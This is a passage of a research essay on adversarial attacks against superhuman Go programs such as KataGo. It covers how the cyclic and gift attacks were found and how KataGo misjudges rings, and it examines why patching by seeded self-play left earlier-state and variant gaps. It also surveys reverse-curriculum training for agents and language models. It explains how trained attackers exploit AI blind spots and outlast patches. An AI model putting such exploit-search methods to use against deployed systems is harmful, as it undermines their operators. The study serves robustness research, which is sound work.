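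The control robots fitted a ring onto a peg in about 10% of attempts and inserted and turned a key in about 2%. They succeeded reliably only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final place. Robots trained backwards from the goal also succeeded from distant positions. The control robots had started from distant positions during training too, but learned only the end of the task. If every attempt from an early state fails, there is no success to reinforce. Self-play in Go avoids part of this problem because one of the two players wins.

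This method also needs a task in which random actions can lead from the goal back to earlier states. Continuing a game of Go after a capture will not restore the earlier position, so a developer would need recorded games. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) worked backwards through a recording of an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They started episodes near the end of the recording and moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from that point on. After about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

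To explain why this helps, they use a row of N states that works like the combination lock of Park and colleagues. An agent that always starts at the first state needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to reach the reward once. If the start is instead placed near the end and gradually moved back, learning the whole task takes on the order of N² steps. The exponential number of steps comes from having to *find* the reward, whereas the disputed claim in *RUDDER* was about passing its value back. An attacker can supply as many failures as a patch needs, but the system may still have to find an escape that takes several correct moves.

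The backward updates in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* keep the usual starting states. On a chain of four states, they found the best path after 5 steps, while updates in random order needed more than 40 to find it almost every time. The Atari version used a weighted mix of the new and old estimates, because fully backward updates tended to build up overestimates. After 10 million frames on each of 49 games, its mean score was 254%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The standard method scored 134%. But on Montezuma's Revenge the backward method scored 0, even in a version trained for 20 million frames. The likely reason is that its episodes almost never reached a reward, so there was no value to pass back. (Salimans and Chen trained for far longer, so the two scores are not a fair comparison.)

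Salimans and Chen's agent had trained at every distance along the recorded route, but small disturbances still hurt it badly. When the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each frame, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. Such disturbances also hurt human players, though less. Adversarial retraining may leave a model similarly vulnerable to variants of an attack, because an attacker does not have to keep to the route in the training data. Salimans and Chen could not get the full method to work on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, and training took too many resources for them to measure how consistent the results were across runs.

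### Start positions in AlphaZero-style training

Trudeau and Bowling tested different starting positions in programs much closer to KataGo. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts some self-play games from the usual first position and the others from positions saved from earlier games or searches. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, they compared four versions of it with standard AlphaZero, with 30 training runs each. By the end of training, the Go-Exploit versions scored 64–67% against AlphaZero in 9×9 Go and 59–64% in Connect Four.

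The Go-Exploit agents' value estimates were also better than AlphaZero's in games played from the starting position, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games. In 9×9 Go, their average squared error was 0.21–0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. Go-Exploit had visited fewer distinct positions early in the game and more later, so practice on later positions may have improved the estimates for whole games.

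That evidence has some weaknesses. Each program's error was measured on its own games, and some programs' games may be easier to predict. Games that start in the middle are also shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many per training step (over 147, compared with 75). The improvement may come from having more final results to learn from rather than from where the games began. Because the errors are averaged over whole games, we also can't tell whether estimates early in a game improved.

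Go-Exploit draws its starts uniformly from the archive, so later in training it spends many games on positions that the program already handles well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead favour positions with high *regret*, defined as

R(sₜ) = [1 / (T − t)] × Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)², summed from i = t to T

Here sₜ is the position after t moves, T is the length of the game, V(sᵢ) is the search's value for the move it chose and z is the final result. Suppose a program loses a game of 100 moves. It rated the first 40 positions as even (0), the next 50 as certain wins (1) and the rest as lost (−1). The regret is about 2.4 at the start of the game, 3.3 at move 40 and 2.0 at move 80. Regret is highest here where the serious misjudgement began, 50 moves before the program first rated its position as lost. Choosing starts by highest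 regret would be useful for a patch, provided that the training games include the failure.

The most relevant test continued the training of a strong 9×9 Go network, which is similar to applying a patch. The network initially won 69.3% of games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds of training with regret-based starts, it won 78.2%. The same number of extra rounds gave 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% with Go-Exploit, which starts from a uniform sample of earlier positions, so neither more training alone nor uniform sampling helped. The Igo Hatsuyoron project lacked this kind of control.

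Tsai and colleagues also followed individual mistakes. In one position, White could win only by forming a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. Within a few rounds, White's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90%. In a second position with the same pattern, it rose from 47% to 85%. This is limited evidence that training on one version of a mistake can correct another.

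Average regret across the Go positions that the program stored and replayed fell from 0.655 to 0.296. Some of that fall would probably have happened without any learning, because the program stores a position after a game in which its estimates were unusually wrong, and its estimates in the next game are likely to be less wrong.

The preferred starts also moved earlier as training went on. At first they often came 20 to 39 moves into the game, and later they came nearer the opening. This would be expected if the program first corrected the mistakes it made later in the game. Tsai and colleagues offer another explanation, that stronger programs reach the complex middle part of the game sooner. They did not train an attacker against the improved network, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it had become harder to exploit.

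### Partial solutions for language models

A worked solution to a mathematics problem is also a chain of steps, so developers can give a language model the first part of a correct solution and reward it for finishing the rest. *Reverse curricula* begin with nearly complete solutions and reveal less as training proceeds. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) placed starting points at line breaks or at regular intervals. *IRIS* (2026) turns a solution with n steps into n − 1 exercises, ranging from finishing the last part to solving the whole problem.

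Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust how much of the rationale they reveal separately for each problem, showing less when the model succeeds and more when it fails. They tested this on a chain of 16 steps, each of which depended on the one before. A model that guessed would complete the whole chain about once in 65,000 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning after supervised training stayed at a reward of 0.1, which the model earned just for using the right format. With the adaptive method, the model learned the task in under 700 training rounds, while the 2024 method reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000. But the adaptive method didn't benefit models already tuned to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to patching a finished chatbot.

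The best starting point may lie partway along the chain. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) analyses what starting from a partial solution adds to learning from the full reference solution. The benefit depends mainly on the probability that the model finds a different correct ending, multiplied by how unfamiliar the reference ending is to the model. This product is close to zero near the end of a solution, where there is little left to replace, and at the start of a hard problem, where the model almost never succeeds.

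Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained a language-model agent from starting points that moved backwards along recordings of successful runs, and measured its success at different distances from the goal. They counted a starting point as reliable if the agent succeeded from it more than 80% of the time. The reliable region grew steadily backwards across three checkpoints, and by the third it reached points with about 60% of the steps still to go. The agent was less reliable from earlier points. Stopping training there would leave errors in the early part of the chain, as in an earlier-state gap, but in a skill rather than an exploit.

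The method relies on the fact that a state just outside the reliable region may be only a few actions away from it. The agent tries several short action sequences, then attempts to finish the task several times from the end of each one. A sequence earns credit if the success rate from its endpoint is above average. The recordings cover only successful routes, so a second training stage adds states that the agent reaches by itself.

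Du and colleagues changed both the starting states and the way the agent receives credit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method reached a success rate of 90.1% on simulated household tasks and 80.2% on simulated online shopping. In earlier work, GRPO, a common training method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit, had reached 72.8% and 56.8%. Because Du and colleagues made both changes, the improvement cannot be attributed to the starting states alone.

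A language model may also be able to recover from earlier mistakes by starting its answer again instead of correcting them. *Re²* (2026) cuts off the model's own answers at random points, up to 80% of the way through, and trains the model to choose whether to continue or start again. Restarting can help even if the model can't identify which step was wrong. A Go program can't restart, because it has to continue from the position its earlier moves created.

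## How KataGo loses to the cyclic attack long before the capture

In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo's position is usually lost well before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for these experiments, KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence even many moves after it can no longer save the ring.

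### How the attacker learned

Wang and colleagues found this strategy by training an attacker, starting from random weights, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In self-play, a program's tree search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, but the attacker's search used KataGo's network instead. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not read its weights.

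A random player would lose almost every game against a strong opponent and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against an early KataGo network and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. They then gradually gave the strongest network more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass when ending the game made it lose. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule that restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule, and it found the cyclic attack. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computing power they estimated for KataGo's own training. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate for KataGo, which would make the share about 10%.

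The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search at that level is not a practical defence.

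Even these win rates understate how often KataGo reaches a lost position. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the attacker lost 9, but in 5 of those it had a winning position before it let the ring escape. KataGo therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 games, although it lost only 41.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, analysed a typical game in *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against a slightly earlier version of the attacker.

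The attacker's opening moves were poor. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have been well ahead. At move 20 the attacker began a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, but it became the inside group of the attack. Elsewhere the attacker mostly played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped the attacker later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it left some of the attacker's moves there unanswered.

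At move 74 the attacker began to use its "dead" stones to set up the outer encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left and led KataGo to connect them into a ring around the inside group.

KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 189, when a simple move would have saved it and led to a win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the attacker won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves. (One sentence of the analysis assigns move 189 to the attacker, but KataGo was Black, which plays the odd-numbered moves, and the analysis also gives the point where KataGo should have played at that move.)

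For the first 188 moves, a high estimate was right only for a player who would find the saving move, and KataGo missed it. After move 189, a high estimate was wrong even for a perfect player.

*Game analysis* also gives KataGo's predictions for part of a different game, in which it played White with 4,096 visits:

| Move | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
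| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | the attacker captures the ring |

The swings came during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. KataGo's estimate fell below 1% as early as 23 moves before the capture, but later rose back above that. The analysis does not identify the last avoidable state in this game, so we can't tell which estimates were right.

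Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and that its estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. A developer who collected training positions only from the point where the estimate fell would therefore often collect positions that were already lost.

### Why the distance matters

Tseng and colleagues note that in a cyclic attack the deciding move can come a "virtually arbitrary" number of moves before the loss becomes visible. In the gift attack, covered in the next section, this distance is short and fixed. A simplified race between two groups shows why it can vary so much in the cyclic attack.

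Suppose KataGo's ring cannot make two eyes, so it can survive only by capturing one of the groups around it. That group has m liberties and shares none with the ring. If it is KataGo's turn, it wins the race as long as the ring has at least m liberties too. The last state in which KataGo can still save the ring is therefore the one where the ring has exactly m liberties. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the attacker needs m moves to capture the ring, so the capture comes on the 2m-th move from that state, counting both players' moves. This is six moves when m = 3 and thirty when m = 15. The attacker can increase the number by giving its outer groups more liberties.

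Human attackers use this method. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the attacker's games and then played it without computer help. In one of these games, against a bot based on KataGo, the ring was by move 189 (coincidentally the same number as above) unable to escape, although it still had several liberties. Pelrine captured it at move 237.

Wang and colleagues examined 50 of KataGo's losses, 25 with 1,600 visits and 25 with ten million. They counted the moves from the last one at which KataGo could have won to the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves with 1,600 visits and 8.4 with ten million. These figures are much smaller than the gaps in the game records, partly because the attacker does not always capture immediately once the ring has no escape.

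The average distance is probably longer because the attacker learned to push the last avoidable state further back from the capture. Partway through training, it used a similar attack with large groups that were often not rings, and KataGo could usually still save its stones right up to the capture. That attack won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, where successful attacks seemed to need a distance of at least three moves. Towards the end of training, the attacker produced rings with longer distances and began to win consistently against KataGo with more search.

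No fixed number of moves before the capture is therefore always early enough for a patch to target. In many of the games that Wang and colleagues measured, training on positions from the last ten moves before the capture would include the last position where KataGo could still avoid the loss. But if that position came thirty moves before the capture, all the training positions would be too late. The patch could still help if the corrected estimates spread to earlier positions, or if search from those positions reached the corrected ones.

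In six of the games with 1,600 visits, however, the deciding move came only three moves before the capture. When Wang and colleagues reran these six positions with 100,000 visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in four of them. With 500,000 visits it got five right, and the last one needed between 1 million and 2.5 million. A search of 100,000 positions is large enough to look three moves ahead, so distance alone does not explain these failures. The network probably directs the search elsewhere, because it rates the ring as safe or gives the important moves very little probability.

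More search generally helped. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had played a losing move in each of another ten positions, all at the last avoidable state. It found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

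### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested why the network rates these rings as safe. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer mainly combines information from each point on the board with information from the points next to it. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers.

Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the stones. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the result on. In a group shaped like a line or a tree, the total stops at the ends, but in a ring it comes back to where it started. Unless the network keeps track of which stones it has already included, it then counts the same liberties again. Wu hypothesizes that KataGo's network makes this mistake and so judges the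 ring to be very safe whatever its real situation.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker's outer group has 15 liberties and the network counts each of the ring's liberties three times. The last chance to save the ring comes when it has 15 liberties left, but the network counts 45. Its count does not fall to 15 until the ring has only five, ten attacker moves too late. The same error would affect the network's estimate at every earlier point after the ring closed.

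Ordinary self-play would do little to correct a method that fails only on large rings that are not already safe for other reasons. Wu estimates that such rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the method would almost always give the right answer.

The best evidence comes from positions edited to break the loop. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the loop by changing the colour of a single stone. This affected the score by at most one point and left the liberties, the best next moves and the life or death of every group unchanged, yet it dramatically changed the estimates of many KataGo networks. Wu found that breaking the loop removes the error even when the inside group stays surrounded, so the surrounded group is not enough to cause it.

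Wang and colleagues then found that two or three of the 256 channels at layer 26 (separate maps of the board that the network computes) responded very differently to the closed ring and the opened one. Those channels showed no unusual difference when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken.

This is strong evidence that the closed loop causes the misjudgement, but weaker evidence for repeated counting in particular, because any method of judging groups that fails on loops could produce the same results. Wang and colleagues also caution that these channels may only reflect an error that began in earlier layers.

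### Testing a network without convolutions

If the fault came from passing information between neighbours, programs with other convolutional networks should share it, and a program with a different kind of network might not. The results supported the first prediction. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Pelrine did better by hand. *Human games* lists Pelrine's wins against KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and 14 wins in 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server. Pelrine also captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

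To test the second prediction, Tseng and colleagues attacked the program that lost the Flying Dagger game. Its network is a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. The program's estimated strength was superhuman at 65,536 visits per move.

The original attacker, with no extra training, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one game in *Vision transformer*, the attacker claimed the centre at move 17 and finished its inside group by move 49. The program closed its ring at move 248. It captured the inside group at move 255, but the attacker set up a new one in the same space. The ring was lost by move 283, and the attacker removed it 52 moves later, at move 335.

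One objection is that the network's 16 layers may have been too few to judge a whole 19×19 board. Smaller boards should be easier to judge, but the attack also worked on 13×13. Tseng and colleagues then built an 11×11 position with a loop, in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was roughly correct. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was also close, at 6.5%. More search could therefore correct the error on this small board, but the network's misjudgement still depended on the loop. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

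They also trained a convolutional network with the same settings for comparison. The attacker trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it was not relying on anything specific to transformers. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the networks became stronger.

The transformer result shows that the failure does not require convolutions. Wu could still be right about the counting, because a transformer could also learn a method that fails on loops. But the result makes the scarcity of positions with loops in self-play a more likely common cause.

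In later comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Wu also puts more weight on scarcity. Wu argues that fights around a ring come in a vast number of kinds. The ring may be large or small, may have a large eye, a small eye or no eye, and may be racing against an outside group. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. Self-play explores ordinary fights of this complexity fairly well, but the networks don't carry enough of that learning over to rings. On this view, a patch that corrects one kind of ring could easily leave others uncorrected, which would be a variant gap.

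### An earlier move or a faulty rule

The "earlier cause" of KataGo's loss could be an earlier move, such as move 189, which left the ring without an escape. It could also be the faulty rule the network uses to judge rings. That rule is earlier only in that it was in the network before the game began. It can distort the network's estimate whenever there is a ring on the board, including in the last few moves.

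A network may play better moves against the attack without judging the threatened groups more accurately. As the attacker trained, it won more often against stronger KataGo networks but less often against one early network. Wang and colleagues think the early network did not judge the threatened groups any better, but played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the group. They suggest that extra search could have a similar effect if it made KataGo less likely to form rings.

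The attacker's defeats are ambiguous for the same reason. Pelrine examined ten games the attacker lost, and in all ten it had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it missed the chance. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though usually with moves that also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning. A patched KataGo could therefore win more of these games without judging rings any better.

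Conversely, a patch could prevent the loss even if it left the faulty rule in place at earlier stages. KataGo still had a winning position just before move 189, so learning to save every such ring at that point would be enough.

The one-stone edits could be used to test the rule separately from the moves. A tester could take positions at different distances from the capture, break the loop in each without changing who is winning, and compare the network's estimates for the two versions. If a patch corrected the rule, the difference should shrink at every distance and for rings of every shape. The patch would have left an earlier-state gap if the difference shrank only near the capture, and a variant gap if it shrank only for the ring shapes in the training data. This test requires neither an attacker nor search. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. made such edits in only a handful of positions,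 which is enough to show that the loop matters but not how the error changes with distance.

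## What KataGo gained from training on positions with the cycle already formed

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to patch it against the cyclic attack. They started some self-play games from positions where the ring had already formed, a method they had earlier tried with positions from Igo Hatsuyoron 120 and the Flying Dagger. The training therefore covered the later part of the failure chain but not the moves that build the ring, which makes it the closest real case to the hypothesis. Researchers then trained new attackers against the patched networks.

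### What the seeded games contain

Tseng and colleagues report that, at first, 0.08% of self-play games began from seeded positions. In a post quoted by forum user luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, David Wu explained that professional games contain too few rings to train on, but that the attacker made it much easier to generate semi-random examples. Online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share of seeded games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

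KataGo plays both sides of a seeded game to the end, with one side trying to save the ring and the other trying to capture it. Every position from the seed onwards gets the final result as its value target, so the network is trained on positions where doomed rings are scored as losses many moves before the capture. Playing both sides also gives it practice at capturing and rescuing rings.

The games contain no data on moves before the seed position, so KataGo does not practise deciding whether to surround the attacker's stones or whether to make the connection that closes the loop. It also doesn't face the attacker's style of play, because neither side tries to build a ring while playing poor moves elsewhere. Training on whole games against the attacker would include all this, and the next section describes an attempt to do that.

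The missing moves may not matter if the seeded positions come early enough for KataGo to learn to save the cycle. But Tseng and colleagues do not report how many moves before a capture those positions occur.

Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples may resist those exact noise patterns and still fail on slightly different ones. Before the results came in, Wu wondered in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* whether KataGo's weaknesses were similar, or whether the network could learn one concept after another until no obvious weakness remained. Wu had some hope because every attack so far fell into a clear category, such as passing or rings. Wu reasoned that the network would need only a roughly correct concept of each category, and search would make up for the imprecision.

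### The later steps came first

After about two months of seeded training, Wu reported that the network's move choices and value estimates had changed dramatically for many positions with rings. The estimates were still improving from one network to the next, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

Wu also described the order in which the network learned. About 22 networks into the patch, a player posted a position in which White could kill a ring that had a fairly large eye. Until then, the network had hardly considered the right first move. Search needed roughly 5,000 visits to find it with the second-newest network and roughly 500 with the newest.

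In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, Wu explains that the network presumably could not learn this move until it had learned the simpler steps that follow it. White has to fill the ring's liberties, play back into the middle of a three-point space after Black captures three stones there, and then fill more liberties. The network has to evaluate the ring as killable at each step. Wu expected that networks from earlier in the patch would still have misevaluated the positions after the right move, so a few visits to it would not have been enough. If a network misevaluated several moves in a row, even 10 million visits might not be enough.

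This looks like a correction spreading backwards from later positions to earlier ones, although KataGo's value estimate is trained on game outcomes, which should correct every position in a game at once. The move choices probably slow it down. KataGo's policy learns to copy the search, and the search prefers the first move only if the network already rates the later positions as good for White. The results of the games also depend on the later steps, as they did on Igo Hatsuyoron 120.

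Wu's account is the most direct evidence from KataGo that retraining corrects the last causes of a failure before the earlier ones. But it is an informal reading of a few positions, and it covers only steps after the cycle has formed, so it doesn't show whether KataGo went on to improve at the moves that come before the positions it was trained from.

### Three patched networks and their attackers

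The first test used a network from May 2023, after five months of seeded training. Playing without search, it beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, or 94.1%. An unpatched network had lost all 1,048 of its games without search. Because the patched network was not searching, its own move choices must have improved; it could not have looked ahead to positions that the patch had corrected.

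These games also began from an empty board, so the attacker could play all the early moves that the seeded games leave out. The patched network may still have made the same early choices as before, but they now rarely led to a loss against this attacker.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the patched network for another 168 million steps. The retrained attacker won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 100,000 visits, KataGo lost only 7 of 40 games, though that is too few games to give more than a rough rate. *Early adversarial training* notes that the attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the centre of one side.

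Tseng and colleagues continued with networks from December 2023 and May 2024, each of which had more than twice as much seeded training as the first. They trained three attackers:

- The *continuous* attacker learned against a series of KataGo networks from August to December 2023, as its trainers kept replacing its opponent with the latest version. It uses rings.
- The *gift* attacker also trained against the December 2023 network. It uses a different trick, which has nothing to do with rings.
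- The *big* attacker trained against the May 2024 network, after Wu had added positions from the other two attackers to the seeds in February 2024. Its rings are larger and longer than those of the original attack.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
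| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The fall from 65% to 3% is almost certainly due to the new seeds. The continuous attacker had beaten every network of the same design that Tseng and colleagues tried, and its win rate dropped only after its positions entered the training data. The drop was also faster than after the first patch, which needed several hundred million training steps to take full effect. This may be because the network had already learned the simpler steps of fighting around a ring.

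At 4,096 visits the successive attackers won 47%, 65% and 75% of their games, but this does not mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training and the May 2023 network had a different design from the later two. Training compute is also a poor measure of how hard KataGo was to beat. The big attacker needed 293 GPU-days of further training and the continuous attacker 1,098, but Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring. They stopped training the big attacker while its win rate was still rising, so such an attack could probably win more than 75% of its games.

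The patches did give KataGo some protection. The original attacker won 72% of its games against an unpatched network using 10 million visits per move. The big attacker won 56% against the May 2024 network, which used less than a hundredth as many visits.

Seeding also took little compute. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last unpatched network and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went into seeded games, they used about 55 GPU-days, much less than training any of the attackers did. Tseng and colleagues likewise find that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Discovering which attacks to include takes much more.

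### Where the patched networks lost the ring

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the attack researchers' website, describes individual games against the patched networks. The trained attackers played two of the cyclic games, and Kellin Pelrine played the other two, copying the attackers' strategies by hand.

| KataGo network and visits | Attacker | Ring takes shape | Last chance to save it | End |
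|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, 65,536 | Continuous | Loose ring by move 98, closed some time after 122 | Move 210 | Captured at 217 |
| December 2023, 512 | Pelrine, copying the continuous attacker | Almost closed at move 232 | Move 280 | KataGo resigned after 290 |
| December 2023, 4,096 | Pelrine, copying the big attacker | Outline by move 106 | Move 232 | Captured at 253 |
| May 2024, 65,536 | Big | Closed at move 198 | Move 198 | Captured at 233 |

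In the first three games, KataGo could still have saved the ring long after it formed. Its decisive mistakes came at the stage the seeds were meant to cover, and in the first game the mistake came only seven moves before the capture. People find the way out easy at this stage. Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo only has to capture the attacker's group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring, and the inside group has few liberties. These losses are hard to blame on the missing early moves, because KataGo misjudged rings that were already complete, even though it had practised with complete rings.

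Pelrine's game against KataGo at 512 visits suggests that KataGo had learned part of what the patch was meant to teach it. At move 277 Pelrine played a move that both threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring and filled one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had saved the tail, it would have lost the whole ring. It seems to have detected this, because it gave up the tail and played elsewhere. It then had one more chance to save the ring, by capturing part of the inside group, but did not make the capture.

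Pelrine had failed more than 20 times before this win. In some of those games KataGo detected the danger in time, so Pelrine looked for a last threat that also made sense as an ordinary, valuable capture. Copying the big attacker was much easier and worked on the third attempt, against the same December 2023 network with eight times as many visits. The patched network defended much better against some kinds of ring than others.

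The fourth game is the best candidate for an earlier-state gap. KataGo lost the ring by closing it at move 198, and its opponent captured it 35 moves later. A seeded game that began with this ring already closed would have started too late to include the decision to close it.

The missing decision is probably only part of the explanation. If the network had evaluated this closed ring as lost, a search of 65,536 visits should have rejected the move that closed it, so the network most likely evaluated the ring incorrectly. The cause may have been that the ring was larger than those in the seeds, which would be a variant gap, or that the capture was further away, which would be an earlier-state gap. One game is not enough to tell which.

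### A blind spot of two or three moves

The gift attack is a case where a mistake and its consequences are close together. It depends on *positional superko*, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

KataGo starts with one stone in a small space next to an attacker's group that ought to die. It adds a second stone there for no good reason, and the attacker captures both. The rule forbids capturing one stone back, because that would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added the second stone. The attacker uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which saves the group.

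In one game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the attacker two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. After the attacker made an eye at move 263, offering stones again would save the attacker's group. KataGo did so at move 344, the attacker captured the two stones at move 345, and the group was alive at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost.

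The set-up took more than a hundred moves, but KataGo could have avoided the loss at any point before move 344 by not offering the stones. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the writer Gwern suggested that the gift attack might work by pushing the collapse too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu disagreed, describing it as a simple blind spot of two or three moves, which is why more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the cyclic attack.

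Wu's best guess at the cause is that the network has overgeneralized from ordinary games, where similar shapes are fairly common but the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The superko rule also almost never affects who wins. When Wu changed the rule setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it was apparently not using the setting.

The gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games after Wu added positions from its games to the seeds. The hypothesis would predict this. In a chain this short, a seed taken shortly before the visible failure can easily include the last avoidable state, so a late patch should be enough.

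The comparison with the cyclic attack is weak, however, because Tseng and colleagues did not retrain the gift attacker. The only attacker they trained against the May 2024 network started from an earlier cyclic attacker. We know that an old cyclic attacker failed and a new one succeeded, but for the gift attack we know only that the old one failed. The continuous attacker's win rate also fell almost to zero after the same update, even though its failure chain is longer, so the patch worked about equally well on the one measure available for both.

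Even the 0% is hard to interpret. The gift attacker also did poorly against older KataGo networks without this patch, although the ones Wu examined misjudged the same positions. The attacker seems to have been so specialised to the December 2023 network that it could lose to other networks with the same blind spot. Changing the superko setting again would be a better test. If the patched network has learned the rule, its estimates for these positions should now change with the setting.

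### Other rings or earlier moves?

The cyclic results fit a variant gap better than a lack of practice in the early moves. The May 2024 network almost always beat the continuous attacker from an empty board, but usually lost to the big attacker at the same number of visits. Its seeded positions gave it no practice in the moves that build either kind of ring, so the lack of early moves cannot by itself explain the difference. The big attacker also beat older networks, including the December 2023 one. The weakness to large rings therefore apparently predates the 2024 patch, which fixed the weakness that the continuous attacker exploited but not this one.

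Wu cautions against reading too much into which ring an attacker uses. Once an attacker has one that works, its training gives it little push to find others, so the move from the corner to the side after the first patch could be partly chance. The continuous attacker may have narrowed in this way, since it made almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patch had left fewer openings, which pushed the attacker to specialise. Although chance might explain why each attacker settled on its ring, it does not explain why the same network could defend against one and not the other.

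A better objection is that a different ring can also change how long before the capture the last chance to prevent it comes. In the two games by trained attackers, that chance came 7 moves before the capture for the continuous attacker and 35 moves before it for the big attacker. The big attacker connected its outer stones, which gave its surrounding groups more liberties, and this tends to lengthen the gap. If these games are typical, the 2024 patch may have failed because the decisive choice came earlier, and the new shape mattered only because it caused that change.

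The patched networks also kept building rings around the attackers' groups, as expected if the seeds did not affect those early choices. Building a ring is not necessarily an error, because KataGo was usually still winning when it did so. In Pelrine's 4,096-visit game, KataGo made an eye for its ring at move 142, which was odd because it could have taken points elsewhere. Pelrine's analysis treats the move as a possible sign that KataGo had detected the danger 90 moves before its last chance. If so, the training had partly corrected its play at that earlier stage, but not early enough to change the result.

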